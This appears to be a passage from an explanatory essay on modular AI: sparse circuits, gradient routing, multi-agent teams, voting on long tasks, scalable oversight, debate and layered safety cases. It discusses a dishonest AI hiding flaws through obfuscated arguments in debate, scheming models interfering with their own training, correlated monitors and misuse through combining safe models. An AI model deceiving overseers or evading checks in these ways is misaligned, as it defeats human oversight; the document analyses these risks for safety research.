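Developers can instead try to create separable parts during training. Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of a model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then looked for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could do a given task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted text equally well. One circuit decides whether a line of code should end with a single or a double quotation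 mark. In it, one neuron detects quotation marks and another detects their type. Attention then copies the type to the end of the line.

When Gao and colleagues switched off just the circuit for a task, the model did very badly on that task, so the circuit is necessary as well as sufficient. A circuit is removable only if the model can still do other tasks without it. This is more likely when the circuit is small, because it has fewer components for other tasks to share. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that researchers could explain many of the weights that remain in a sparse model one at a time. They mostly couldn't do this in dense models, where the same weight may serve many circuits and do something different in each.

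Gao and colleagues estimated that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of similar ability. They also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps that translate between the two, so that the sparse model might help to explain the dense one. Products could then keep using dense models, but the explanation would be only as accurate as the maps.

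Mixture-of-experts models need far less computation per token than models of the same size that use all their weights. In each layer, the neurons form separate groups called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to a few of them. Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released in 2023, has 47 billion weights but uses only about 13 billion for any one token. A computer must still store all 47 billion in memory.

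Mixture-of-experts models are explicitly divided into parts, called experts, but these rarely specialise by subject. Mistral's researchers found no clear link between a paper's subject (biology, philosophy or mathematics) and the experts that processed it, although some experts favoured particular tokens, such as the indentation in code. Developers usually train the router to spread work evenly, because an idle expert wastes memory, and this discourages experts from specialising in rare subjects. Specialisation seems possible if developers aim for it. Han and colleagues cite *Mixture of cognitive reasoners* (AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2026), in which experts modelled on brain networks made a model easier to interpret and steer without reducing its reasoning performance.

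A more direct method confines chosen knowledge to a part that developers can delete. In gradient routing, introduced by Cloud and colleagues in 2024, the developer labels some of the training text, for example as biology, and reserves a group of weights for it. When the model trains on labelled text, only the reserved weights change. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero. Labels are never complete, but the method tolerates some mistakes. Once the reserved weights start to handle biology, they are also active on unlabelled biology text and tend to absorb what the model learns from it.

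Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested an improved version in *Beyond Data Filtering* by training a small model on Wikipedia. When some articles were mislabelled, this method removed knowledge of biology with less damage to other knowledge than leaving the articles labelled as biology out of training did. The removal was also fairly durable. Restoring the knowledge through further training took seven times as many steps as it did after a standard method that tries to suppress knowledge in a finished model. The model learned about other subjects slightly more slowly. That is a very good trade-off if it holds for large models, which have more ways to combine what they have learned. A model that has lost its biology but can still reason about chemistry may work some of it out again, and a user can supply the missing knowledge by pasting a textbook into the prompt.

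### Predicting a model from its components

Even if we know what happens when each component fails alone, we may wrongly predict what happens when several fail together. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name Mary. When they switched off all the attention components they had identified as copying the name, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5 per cent, because other components that had been nearly inactive took over.

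Adding up the results of separate tests can't reveal such backups. If two components can each do a job alone, removing either one does no harm, so the sum wrongly predicts that removing both is harmless too. For a model with 50 components, it takes 50 tests to remove each component, 1,225 to remove every pair and 19,600 to remove every group of three. Near-decomposability would make most of the tests on pairs and larger groups unnecessary, but only if researchers already knew which components belonged together.

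Some predictions from parts are still reasonable today. Switching off the neurons most specific to Chinese will ruin a model's Chinese and leave its English text prediction almost unchanged, at least in models like the three that Armstrong and colleagues studied. Deleting weights that developers reserved for a subject during training will remove most of that subject. Both changes are removals whose side effects researchers have measured. The training text already separated Chinese sharply from English, and developers created the other boundary deliberately.

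Predictions about further training are much less reliable. A developer who fine-tunes a model to write code cannot infer from a map of its code neurons that its medical advice will stay the same, and should test the advice directly. Checking a shared direction, such as the one for harmful answers, may give an early warning with less work than running thousands of test questions, but it can only detect changes along directions that someone has already found.

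## Experiments on AI systems built from many agents

A developer who can't find separable parts inside a model can still divide a task among different models or several copies of one model. The developer then chooses how to split the task and what information passes between the models. People argued about whether advanced AI should be built this way years before anyone could test the idea.

### Services or agents

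In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to picturing very capable AI as a single mind with goals of its own. He pointed out that AI systems come from research and development, which is itself a set of tasks that AI can gradually automate. If developers could automatically produce a new service for any new task, the whole collection would be as general as a single superhuman mind. *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021) describes each service as delivering a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time. In a talk at the EA Global conference (2018), Drexler said that agents would still exist as useful products but would not be central.

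The writer Gwern Branwen had already argued for a different outcome in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI only supplies information and leaves decisions to people, whereas an agent AI acts by itself and learns from what happens. Branwen expected agents to be more intelligent, more efficient and worth more money, so limiting AI to tools would mean giving up large advantages.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Drexler was mainly concerned with whether AI divides into bounded jobs. Branwen was mainly concerned with whether AI or a person takes the actions, and a bounded service can act without a person's approval.

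Products since then have confirmed parts of both. Developers have turned general language models into agents, which pursue a task over many steps by using tools and reacting to the results. Coding assistants, for example, edit files, run tests and try again. Some products are multi-agent systems, in which several agents work on one task and each has a limited job, much as Drexler imagined. But these agents are often copies of one general model with different instructions rather than separately developed services, so they all depend on that model. Multi-agent systems are also expensive. Anthropic has reported that its multi-agent research system uses about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

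### Five ways to organise the same work

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, three agents work alone and a program joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator agent divides the task among three other agents, checks their work and combines it. In a decentralised team, three agents exchange messages over three rounds and try to agree. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the other agents exchange messages.

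The researchers, who work at Google and MIT, tested nine models from three companies on six benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. The table shows how often a single agent succeeded and how much two kinds of team changed that rate. The changes are relative, so +80.8 per cent means a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent of tasks.

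| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Decentralised teams did better than single agents at web browsing (+9.2 per cent) and workplace tasks (+5.6 per cent). Averaged over all the benchmarks and all four kinds of team, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents. The figures for software and command-line tasks come from only 20 tasks each, so the success rate for one model in one arrangement is typically uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

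Logs of the agents' work help to explain the extremes. In one planning task, the goal is to craft a wall from diorite, a type of stone. A single agent looks up the recipe, puts six pieces on the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigns one agent to research the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The first two jobs are unnecessary, because looking up the recipe takes one step and every agent can already see the inventory. In the financial tasks, one agent can read regulatory news, another company filings and a third reports on operations, and none of them needs the others' results until the end. This makes the financial tasks close to nearly decomposable, unlike the planning tasks.

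Kim and colleagues tried to give every arrangement the same computing budget, because otherwise a team might do better just by computing more. They report an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt. On that budget, a single agent, which took about seven turns, gets about 670 tokens per turn, while a hybrid team, which took 44, gets about 110. Adding agents leaves fewer tokens for each turn because larger teams take more turns. The researchers' fitted curve gives about 24 turns for three agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten.

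However, the budgets may not have matched exactly. The appendix allows a single agent ten iterations, while the three workers in a centralised team can have up to 45 between them. The paper also reports that single agents had five times as many successes per thousand tokens as hybrid teams, although the two succeeded almost equally often, which would be impossible if both used the same number of tokens. If the teams did use more, the extra computing may account for some of their gain in finance, and their losses in planning look worse because they occurred despite it.

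### What "17 times the errors" means

According to Kim and colleagues, independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, compared with 1 for a single agent. These figures estimate, from the tokens in the agents' logs, how much extra work coordination failures cause. The highest figure can't mean 17 times as many wrong answers, because single agents already fail more than half of the tasks on average.

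The difference is much smaller when measured by failed tasks. Single agents failed 53.4 per cent of tasks and independent teams failed 63.0 per cent, about 1.2 times as many. Centralised teams failed 53.7 per cent. Central checking therefore seems to undo most of the harm of working separately, but it doesn't make the team better than one agent overall.

The proposed mechanism is plausible. In an independent team, one agent's mistake goes straight into the final answer, whereas an orchestrator can notice that two agents disagree. But the researchers used a single amplification figure for each arrangement across all six benchmarks. After controlling for other measures, such as how many extra turns a team needed, they found no clear effect of amplification on success.

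### Choosing an arrangement in advance

Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation with 20 coefficients to predict how often a system would succeed. Its inputs include the model's general ability, the number of tools, the single agent's success rate and several measures of coordination. On configurations they had left out of the fit, it explained 37.3 per cent of the variation (cross-validated R²). A version with only four coefficients, based on ability, tools and the number of agents, explained 36.0 per cent, so the measures of coordination added very little.

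The equation was much better at picking the best of the five arrangements, which it did for 87 per cent of the configurations left out, compared with the 20 per cent expected from random choice. It can pick the best arrangement even when its forecasts are inaccurate, because forecasts that are 15 points too high for every arrangement still rank them correctly.

The 87 per cent figure is a weaker guide to how well the equation predicts results on new kinds of work. The configurations left out came from the same six benchmarks as the rest. Each benchmark has a different number of tools, so the tool count partly indicates which benchmark a configuration belongs to, and the equation can draw on what worked there for other models. A harder test used three newer models on web browsing. For all three, the equation predicted that a hybrid team would be best, with 56 per cent success. Hybrid teams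 scored between 39 and 44 per cent, and a centralised or decentralised team beat them each time. Someone with an unfamiliar task would learn more from trying a single agent and one or two kinds of team on a sample of it than from the equation.

### A million moves without an error

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another using a third, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 discs. When researchers asked leading models in 2025 to write out the whole solution, the models usually succeeded with up to five or six discs but almost always failed with more.

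Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. Each call received the positions of the discs, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one. The rule alternates between moving the smallest disc one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The call returned a move and the resulting positions, which went to the next call. The method resembles the watchmaker Hora's because each accepted position is a finished piece of work that later mistakes need not destroy.

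Several calls voted on every move. Voting continued until one answer was ahead of every other by k votes. Suppose each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes agree on the same wrong answer. The chance that the right answer wins is:

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

This follows from comparing sequences of votes in pairs. Any sequence in which the right answer wins has k more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, and it is less likely by a factor of (p/(1 − p))ᵏ. If p is 0.99, the odds of being right are 99 to 1 for a single vote and 99³, or about 970,000, to 1 for an answer that leads by three votes.

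Those odds sound ample, but the system has to win more than a million votes in a row. The table shows the results for 1,048,575 moves when p is 0.99:

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move | Chance that every move is right | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

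Raising the required lead from three votes to four adds a third to the cost and makes success almost certain, whereas with a lead of three the system would probably fail. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so much longer tasks need just a few more votes per move.

Small steps make the voting affordable. If each call produces a long run of moves, two calls rarely agree on all of them. With p at 0.99 and a target of 95 per cent success, the formulas in the paper imply that giving each call 100 moves roughly doubles the cost of the whole task, and giving each call 1,000 moves multiplies it by about 17,000.

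In the experiment, the model's error rate was closer to one in 1,000, so Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three. They also threw away any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because both were signs that the model had become confused. This was practical because each discarded answer contained only one move rather than a complete solution. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

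The result is impressive, but it covers one puzzle whose steps the researchers knew in advance. They supplied the strategy, so the model calls only had to carry it out. A short computer program can do the same job, as the researchers acknowledge. They chose models without access to such tools to test how reliably the models follow instructions. Most of the researchers work at the AI lab of Cognizant, an IT services company that stands to gain if businesses adopt methods like this one.

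They also made a first attempt at tasks where the agents weren't given the steps. Agents proposed ways to split a multiplication into simpler problems, and other agents voted on the proposals and on the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95 per cent of those with two six-digit numbers. This is some evidence that models can find the steps as well as carry them out, but textbooks already explain how to split a multiplication. There is rarely an accepted method for writing a business plan or solving a scientific problem, and two good answers may not match exactly, which makes votes hard to count.

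### Errors that agents share

The voting formula assumes that errors are independent. If three agents are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80 per cent of the time, and the second and third agents add nothing. Forecasters had the same problem with the news stories that all came from one press release.

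Meyerson and colleagues found signs of such errors in their data. They counted the moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Independent errors would have produced at most one or two such moves in the whole run, but there were many more when they accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those answers removed many of the shared errors but hardly changed the average error rate. The average error rate is therefore a poor guide to whether voting will work.

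The 10,241st move took 18 votes to settle. The prompt listed the discs on each peg from bottom to top. In the wrong answers the paper prints, the model treated disc 14, at the bottom of one peg, as the top disc, and so moved disc 13 onto that peg. Separate calls made the same mistake. The right answer eventually won, but it could have lost. Suppose the model is right only 40 per cent of the time on one move and always right on the others. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the chance of completing the puzzle is 23 per cent. Raising the required lead to four lowers the chance to 16 per cent, because extra votes make the model's most frequent answer more likely to win.

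Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each vote to make agents more varied, but texts can differ in wording and still be very similar in content. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let three copies of a model converse for 1,000 rounds without a set topic. They tracked meaning with embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The models kept using new words, but their conversations stayed close in meaning to their starting point. Human discussions on Reddit ranged more widely than the models' conversations on the same topics.

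Kong and colleagues tried 13 ways of preventing this, and none worked reliably. One was raising the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of words more random. Raising it from 0 to 2 increased the vocabulary of one model, Phi-4, about 36-fold, but its score for diversity of meaning within a conversation fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Combining models from different families didn't reliably help either. A single model that kept reading its own output showed a similar pattern, so the agents' influence on one another can't be the whole cause.

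This is only indirect evidence about voting. Kong and colleagues measured open-ended conversation, which has no right answers, whereas in tasks that do have them, convergence on the truth is welcome. The calls in the puzzle also had no access to one another's votes, so the finding is more relevant to decentralised teams, whose agents read each other's messages before they agree. For both kinds of system, it is a reason to count how often agents make the same mistake rather than infer independence from their varied wording.

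Kim and colleagues tested 13 teams that combined different models on web browsing. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model, and decentralised ones scored 2 points higher. But nearly all the mixed teams combined a strong and a weak model from the same company, so the test mostly shows the effect of including a weaker model. A better test would combine equally capable models from different companies and count the errors they share.

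### When dividing the work helps

The Minecraft tasks and the Hanoi puzzle both consist of steps that depend on earlier ones, yet dividing the work ruined performance on the first and made the second possible. Dependence between steps therefore can't explain the difference. In the puzzle, each call needs only the positions of the discs and the previous move, which fit in a few lines. The moves are strongly coupled, but the interface between them is small and complete. The planning teams divided a short job by role, so each agent had to describe to the others information that a single agent would already have had.

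The two experiments also handled token use differently. Meyerson and colleagues used at least three votes on every move, whereas Kim and colleagues intended to keep the token budget fixed, so a team that used tokens on messages had fewer left for the task. A developer willing to use more tokens for reliability may sensibly choose a team that would be outperformed under a fixed budget.

Dividing work among agents therefore looks worthwhile in two situations. In the first, the agents can work for a long time without each other's results, as in the financial tasks. In the second, the task is too long for a model to finish without a mistake, each step can pass on everything the next one needs, and errors on a given step are mostly independent. A single agent is better for a task with a few closely linked steps that all fit in its context.

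The first advantage may shrink as models get stronger. Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of tasks. This rule fitted 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark for software and command-line tasks. It failed on workplace tasks, where decentralised teams did better than single agents that already succeeded 62.9 per cent of the time. The pattern is partly arithmetic, because a success rate of 35 per cent can nearly triple, while one of 80 per cent can rise by at most a quarter.

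The researchers call this their most robust finding, but it is supported less strongly than that suggests by their strictest test, which accounts for similarity among results from the same benchmark. The statistically significant coefficient in that test shows only that systems do better on tasks that single agents also do well on. The coefficient for whether extra agents help less on those tasks has a P value of 0.105, so chance could explain it.

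Results for the three newer models are also mixed. On web browsing, GPT-5.2 succeeded 45 per cent of the time alone and 48 per cent in its best team, a difference that could easily be luck on 100 tasks. Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36 to 50 per cent. Developers have since released much more capable models, which will pass 45 per cent on many more tasks. But people also give better models harder work, and a single agent may again fail most of the time.

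On very long tasks, better models reduce the number of votes needed long before they make voting unnecessary. A model that made one error in 100,000 moves would have about one chance in 36,000 of completing the 20-disc puzzle without voting. It would almost certainly succeed if the winning answer for each move needed a lead of two votes. To have a 90 per cent chance without voting, it would need an error rate of about one in ten million. For this puzzle, a capable model with access to a computer could instead write a program that lists the moves.

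## Checking AI work and AI systems part by part

A person can easily check a solution to the Towers of Hanoi by comparing each move with the rules, but may need days to check a long research report or a large program that an AI system wrote in minutes. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of checking AI work that is too long or too hard for people to check directly. Many of these methods split the work into pieces that a person can judge, so their success depends on how well those judgements combine.

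### Building answers from smaller ones

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. Suppose a person has to choose between two designs for a city's transit system, and has an AI model that can answer only simple questions. One copy of the model estimates construction costs, another forecasts passenger numbers, and the person weighs the answers. The developer then trains the model to give the combined answer directly. Copies of the improved model can handle harder subquestions, so the person can repeat the process on a harder problem.

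They tested this on five artificial tasks. In one, the model receives a rule for rearranging 64 items and has to work out where an item ends up after up to 63 rounds. The system splits a question about 20 rounds into two, first finding where the item is after ten rounds and then where ten more would take it. The model learned from 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, depending on the task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

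A hand-written program split the problems, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can split real ones, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledged. The finished model also doesn't keep the tree of subquestions and may solve a problem in a completely different way. So an overseer who approved every piece of the training examples still hasn't checked the finished model's reasoning.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried a similar approach on novels. A version of GPT-3 summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one short summary covered the book. People judged each summary only against the text it was made from, so they didn't have to read the whole book. Each judgement from someone who had read it would have cost more than 50 times as much.

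In the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than those written by people. Whole-book summaries scored lower than summaries at any single level of the tree, because errors from each level carried through to the top.

Splitting the text into passages caused some errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model didn't see it and reported a marriage proposal. The model did receive summaries of earlier passages, but summaries leave out small details, and a detail near the start of a detective story may matter only at the end. Chapters of a novel can therefore be strongly coupled through facts too minor to appear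 in any chapter's summary.

### When the AI prepares the pieces

More recent experiments have tested whether people judge better when an AI model splits the question for them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence. The model divided each question into subtasks, suggested answers and gave people the subtasks on which its confidence was low. It then combined the results.

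Compared with people working unaided, accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on fact-finding, 25 on questions about long texts and 18 on very hard academic questions. It didn't rise on three sets of questions about deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the subtasks covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI in it was being deceptive. That is plausible, since each statement in a deceptive conversation may look innocent by itself. The samples were small, though. The results cover only the roughly 60 per cent of questions not used for tuning, and about ten of these were very hard academic questions, so the 18-point gain is about two questions.

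Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, ran a larger test with 416 raters and 3,957 questions, on subjects such as bias and unsafe plans by AI agents. The most common answer among three raters was right 62.5 per cent of the time without help and 64.5 per cent with subtasks prepared by Google's Gemini. With this help, people's accuracy rose by 11.5 points on questions that Gemini answered correctly by itself, but fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent on questions it got wrong.

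People were right and Gemini wrong on about 13 in every 100 questions without help, but on about 8 with it. This fall matters more for oversight, because a person who agrees with a correct answer adds nothing to it. Raters may have had too little left to do. For example, Gemini had already filled in answers to 96 per cent of the subtasks on questions about different cultures. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not establish cause. If the help did cause the fall, the person and the AI shared a dependency, because both relied on the same division of the question into subtasks and mostly the same partial answers.

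People can instead divide the checking by expertise. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers tasks that no single expert can judge, and uses labels that only rule out one answer. A heart specialist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure that the heart is not the cause. Suppose each question has four answers, and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. If experts rule out the AI's answer on 10 per cent of questions, the AI is probably wrong on about 30 per cent, because experts catch a wrong answer only a third of the time. This method estimates the AI's overall accuracy but can't confirm that any particular answer is right.

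### A flaw that nobody can find

Suppose a person checks an argument with 100 steps and is rightly 99 per cent sure of each one. If errors are independent, the chance that all 100 steps are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The argument therefore probably contains a mistake, even though each step looks sound. For the argument to have a 90 per cent chance of containing no mistakes, each step would need about a 99.9 per cent chance of being right.

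A dishonest AI system could exploit this in a debate, an oversight method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. One system defends an answer and another attacks it. The defender splits its claim into smaller ones, the opponent challenges one of these, and they continue until the dispute is narrow enough for a person to settle. A dispute about a large program might narrow to which version of a library it uses, which a person can look up without reading the program.

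The opponent may lose even when it is right. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a defender that claims a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both systems can run a quick test that shows the number has factors, but not what they are. The defender divides the possible factors into, say, ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. At least one of these claims must be false, but finding out which would require factoring the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. If the opponent guesses, it will probably challenge a true claim and lose. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

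In prover-estimator debate, the opponent, called the estimator, estimates the probability that each smaller claim is true and no longer has to find the flaw. The defender, or prover, then picks a claim and states whether the estimate is too high or too low. The prover's reward is proportional to the size of the error in the estimate.

Suppose exactly one of ten claims is false and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true, while stating that one of them must be false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover splits that claim into ten more, the next estimate will be off by about 1 point. A prover that can't find the flaw therefore gains very little, and it can no longer win by hiding a flaw from both sides.

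Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the estimator needs computing power comparable to the prover's, provided each claim splits into only a few smaller ones. If each claim splits into q smaller ones, their upper limit on the computing power needed includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 64 when q is 2 and about a billion when q is 10.

For an honest prover to win, its argument must also be stable, meaning that small doubts about the smaller claims create only a small doubt about the conclusion. If the probability that each smaller claim is wrong is at most ε, the probability that the conclusion is wrong must be at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4 per cent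 chance of being wrong.

An argument that needs all 100 of its steps is much less stable. If each step is wrong 1 per cent of the time and no two are ever wrong at the same time, the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ is 100. ρ must be much smaller than the number of claims in each split for the method to take less work than checking the full argument. The method therefore suits conclusions that rest on many overlapping pieces of evidence better than those that rest on long chains of deduction.

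If an honest prover has only unstable arguments, the method rejects its correct answer, which is usually a safer mistake than accepting a false answer. The proof also assumes that the honest prover can answer all of its own smaller claims and that people judge the last one correctly. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected an error in an earlier version's definition of stability. Nobody yet knows how many real arguments are stable enough.

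### From safe components to a safe system

Engineers who certify a system one component at a time also need a way to combine the results. Computer scientists have used a rule called assume-guarantee reasoning for this since the early 1980s. If one component always keeps condition A true, and another guarantees result G whenever A is true, the two together guarantee G.

Suppose an AI agent requests payments for a firm and a separate program makes them. The program refuses any payment above £500, so the firm spends at most £10,000 a day if the program receives no more than 20 requests a day. A limiter on the agent guarantees that it sends no more than 20. An engineer can therefore verify the £10,000 limit by testing the limiter and the payment program separately.

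Then the firm adds a second agent with an identical limiter. Each agent still sends at most 20 requests and the program still refuses payments above £500, but the firm can now spend £20,000 a day. Every component meets its specification, as in Leveson's Mars lander example, and the engineer will notice the problem only by rechecking the assumption.

The rule also doesn't apply if two guarantees depend on each other. Suppose one agent guarantees secure code if a reviewer has listed the risks, and the reviewer guarantees a list of the risks if the code is secure enough to analyse. If neither condition is met, both agents have kept their guarantees even though the code is insecure. Engineers can avoid this by making each guarantee depend only on what the other component did earlier, and checking that both start in a safe state.

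Guarantees are hard to get for AI models. An engineer can prove that a limiter stops at 20 requests, but tests on a model show only how often it behaved well on the tested inputs. Trained networks also rarely have a separable part that an engineer could certify instead. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that some guarantees are impossible because harm depends on context the model doesn't have. The same email asking staff to open a document may be routine if their employer sends it and an attack if a criminal does. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model, for example in filters that scan emails for dangerous links.

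People can also remove the context deliberately. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes how someone could give the difficult but harmless-looking parts of a task to a capable model, and the openly harmful parts to a weaker model that doesn't refuse. Testing either model alone would miss this. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is less convincing for a model that would try to deceive its users, because that tendency would belong to the model, although the damage would still depend on what the model could access.

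### Layers that fail together

Developers can combine such guarantees in a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did. AI safety cases can rest on several layers of protection. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that the company's strategy was to reduce risk through a "layered safety stack".

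Suppose a developer relies on training to stop a model from attempting harm, containment to limit what it can reach, and monitoring to catch whatever remains. Suppose also that each layer fails in 10 per cent of dangerous situations. If the failures are independent, all three layers fail in 0.1 per cent of those situations. If the layers always fail in the same situations, the figure is 10 per cent, and two of them add no protection.

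The truth is probably somewhere in between. In this table, a shared weakness makes all the layers fail together in some situations, and their other failures are independent. Each layer still fails 10 per cent of the time overall.

| Situations in which a common weakness defeats every layer | All three layers fail | All four fail, if the developer adds another |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 0.01% |
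| 0.5% | 0.59% | 0.51% |
| 2% | 2.05% | 2.00% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

Even a weakness that matters in only one situation in 200 makes all three layers about six times as likely to fail together if they share it. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness then helps very little, so the developer would do better to look for the weakness. It might be a monitor built from the same model it monitors, or an account that controls both the containment and the logs.

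A stack of protections needs only one layer to work, so it is weakest when failures occur together. Correlated errors have the opposite effect on the argument with 100 steps. It needs every step to be right, so it is more likely to be free of mistakes if mistakes tend to occur together. If they always did, it would be free of them 99 per cent of the time.

Testing the layers separately doesn't measure how often they fail together. A few hundred tests are enough to estimate a failure rate of 10 per cent for one layer. But a developer would need about 3,000 tests of the whole stack without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 dangerous situations. Multiplying the three layers' separate failure rates takes far fewer tests, but it assumes that the layers fail independently, which the developer still needs to establish.

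The evidence in a safety case can have the same problem. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, consider a developer who uses AI agents to investigate whether the next model is scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). The agents might write ten papers that each suggest it isn't. Suppose the developer initially puts the chance of scheming at 50 per cent, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about one in 1,000. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and are worthless if it is wrong. If the theory still has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of scheming is about 5 per cent, even if nobody made a mistake in any of the papers.

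Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to be more correlated because copies of a model share weights and training data. The links can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once.

They argue that existing methods of scalable oversight can't yet combine judgements that are correlated in complicated ways. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator can state how a few claims depend on one another, but the work grows too fast for it to do this for hundreds of papers at once. They haven't supported this argument with an experiment, but suggest testing it by measuring how well agents predict sets of related events. They also propose having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check, which would leave fewer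 correlations to model.

### Separating roles and information

Controlling what each checker sees can make their errors less correlated. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, people who hadn't seen Gemini's suggestions were right more often on the questions it got wrong. Organisations use the same principle when they hire outside auditors or hide authors' names from reviewers.

In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) built a writing system on this principle, citing Simon's watchmakers and his account of near-decomposability. An agent called the Composer drafts a document from a set of sources. The Corroborator compares the draft with the sources and sends it back if any claim lacks support. The Critic then scores the draft out of 100 for clarity and for how well it meets the user's request. The Critic has no software function for opening the sources, so it can't read them even if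 another agent asks it to.

The system completed 327 of 474 tasks. The Corroborator checked 733 documents and judged that 52 per cent contained at least one unsupported claim. In 98 projects with full records, the Critic's score rose by an average of 25 points between the first draft and the last. In one case, a user asked for a literature review but supplied only raw search results. The Composer first invented themes, which the Corroborator rejected. The Composer later submitted a plain list of papers, which scored 28. It then submitted a response that declined to invent a synthesis and offered four alternatives, and this scored 85.

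These results don't establish that separating the roles improved the documents, because Waites did not compare the system with a single agent or with a team whose members could all see everything. He takes the nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents as a sign of quality control, but a checker that tossed a coin would produce the same split. The Corroborator also rejected some claims as fabricated when they described real features that the sources failed to document. The rise in scores is partly automatic, because drafts normally go back for revision until one scores at least 85. All the agents used Claude 4.5 models, so they may have shared blind spots. The system also drafted the paper about itself, under Waites's direction.

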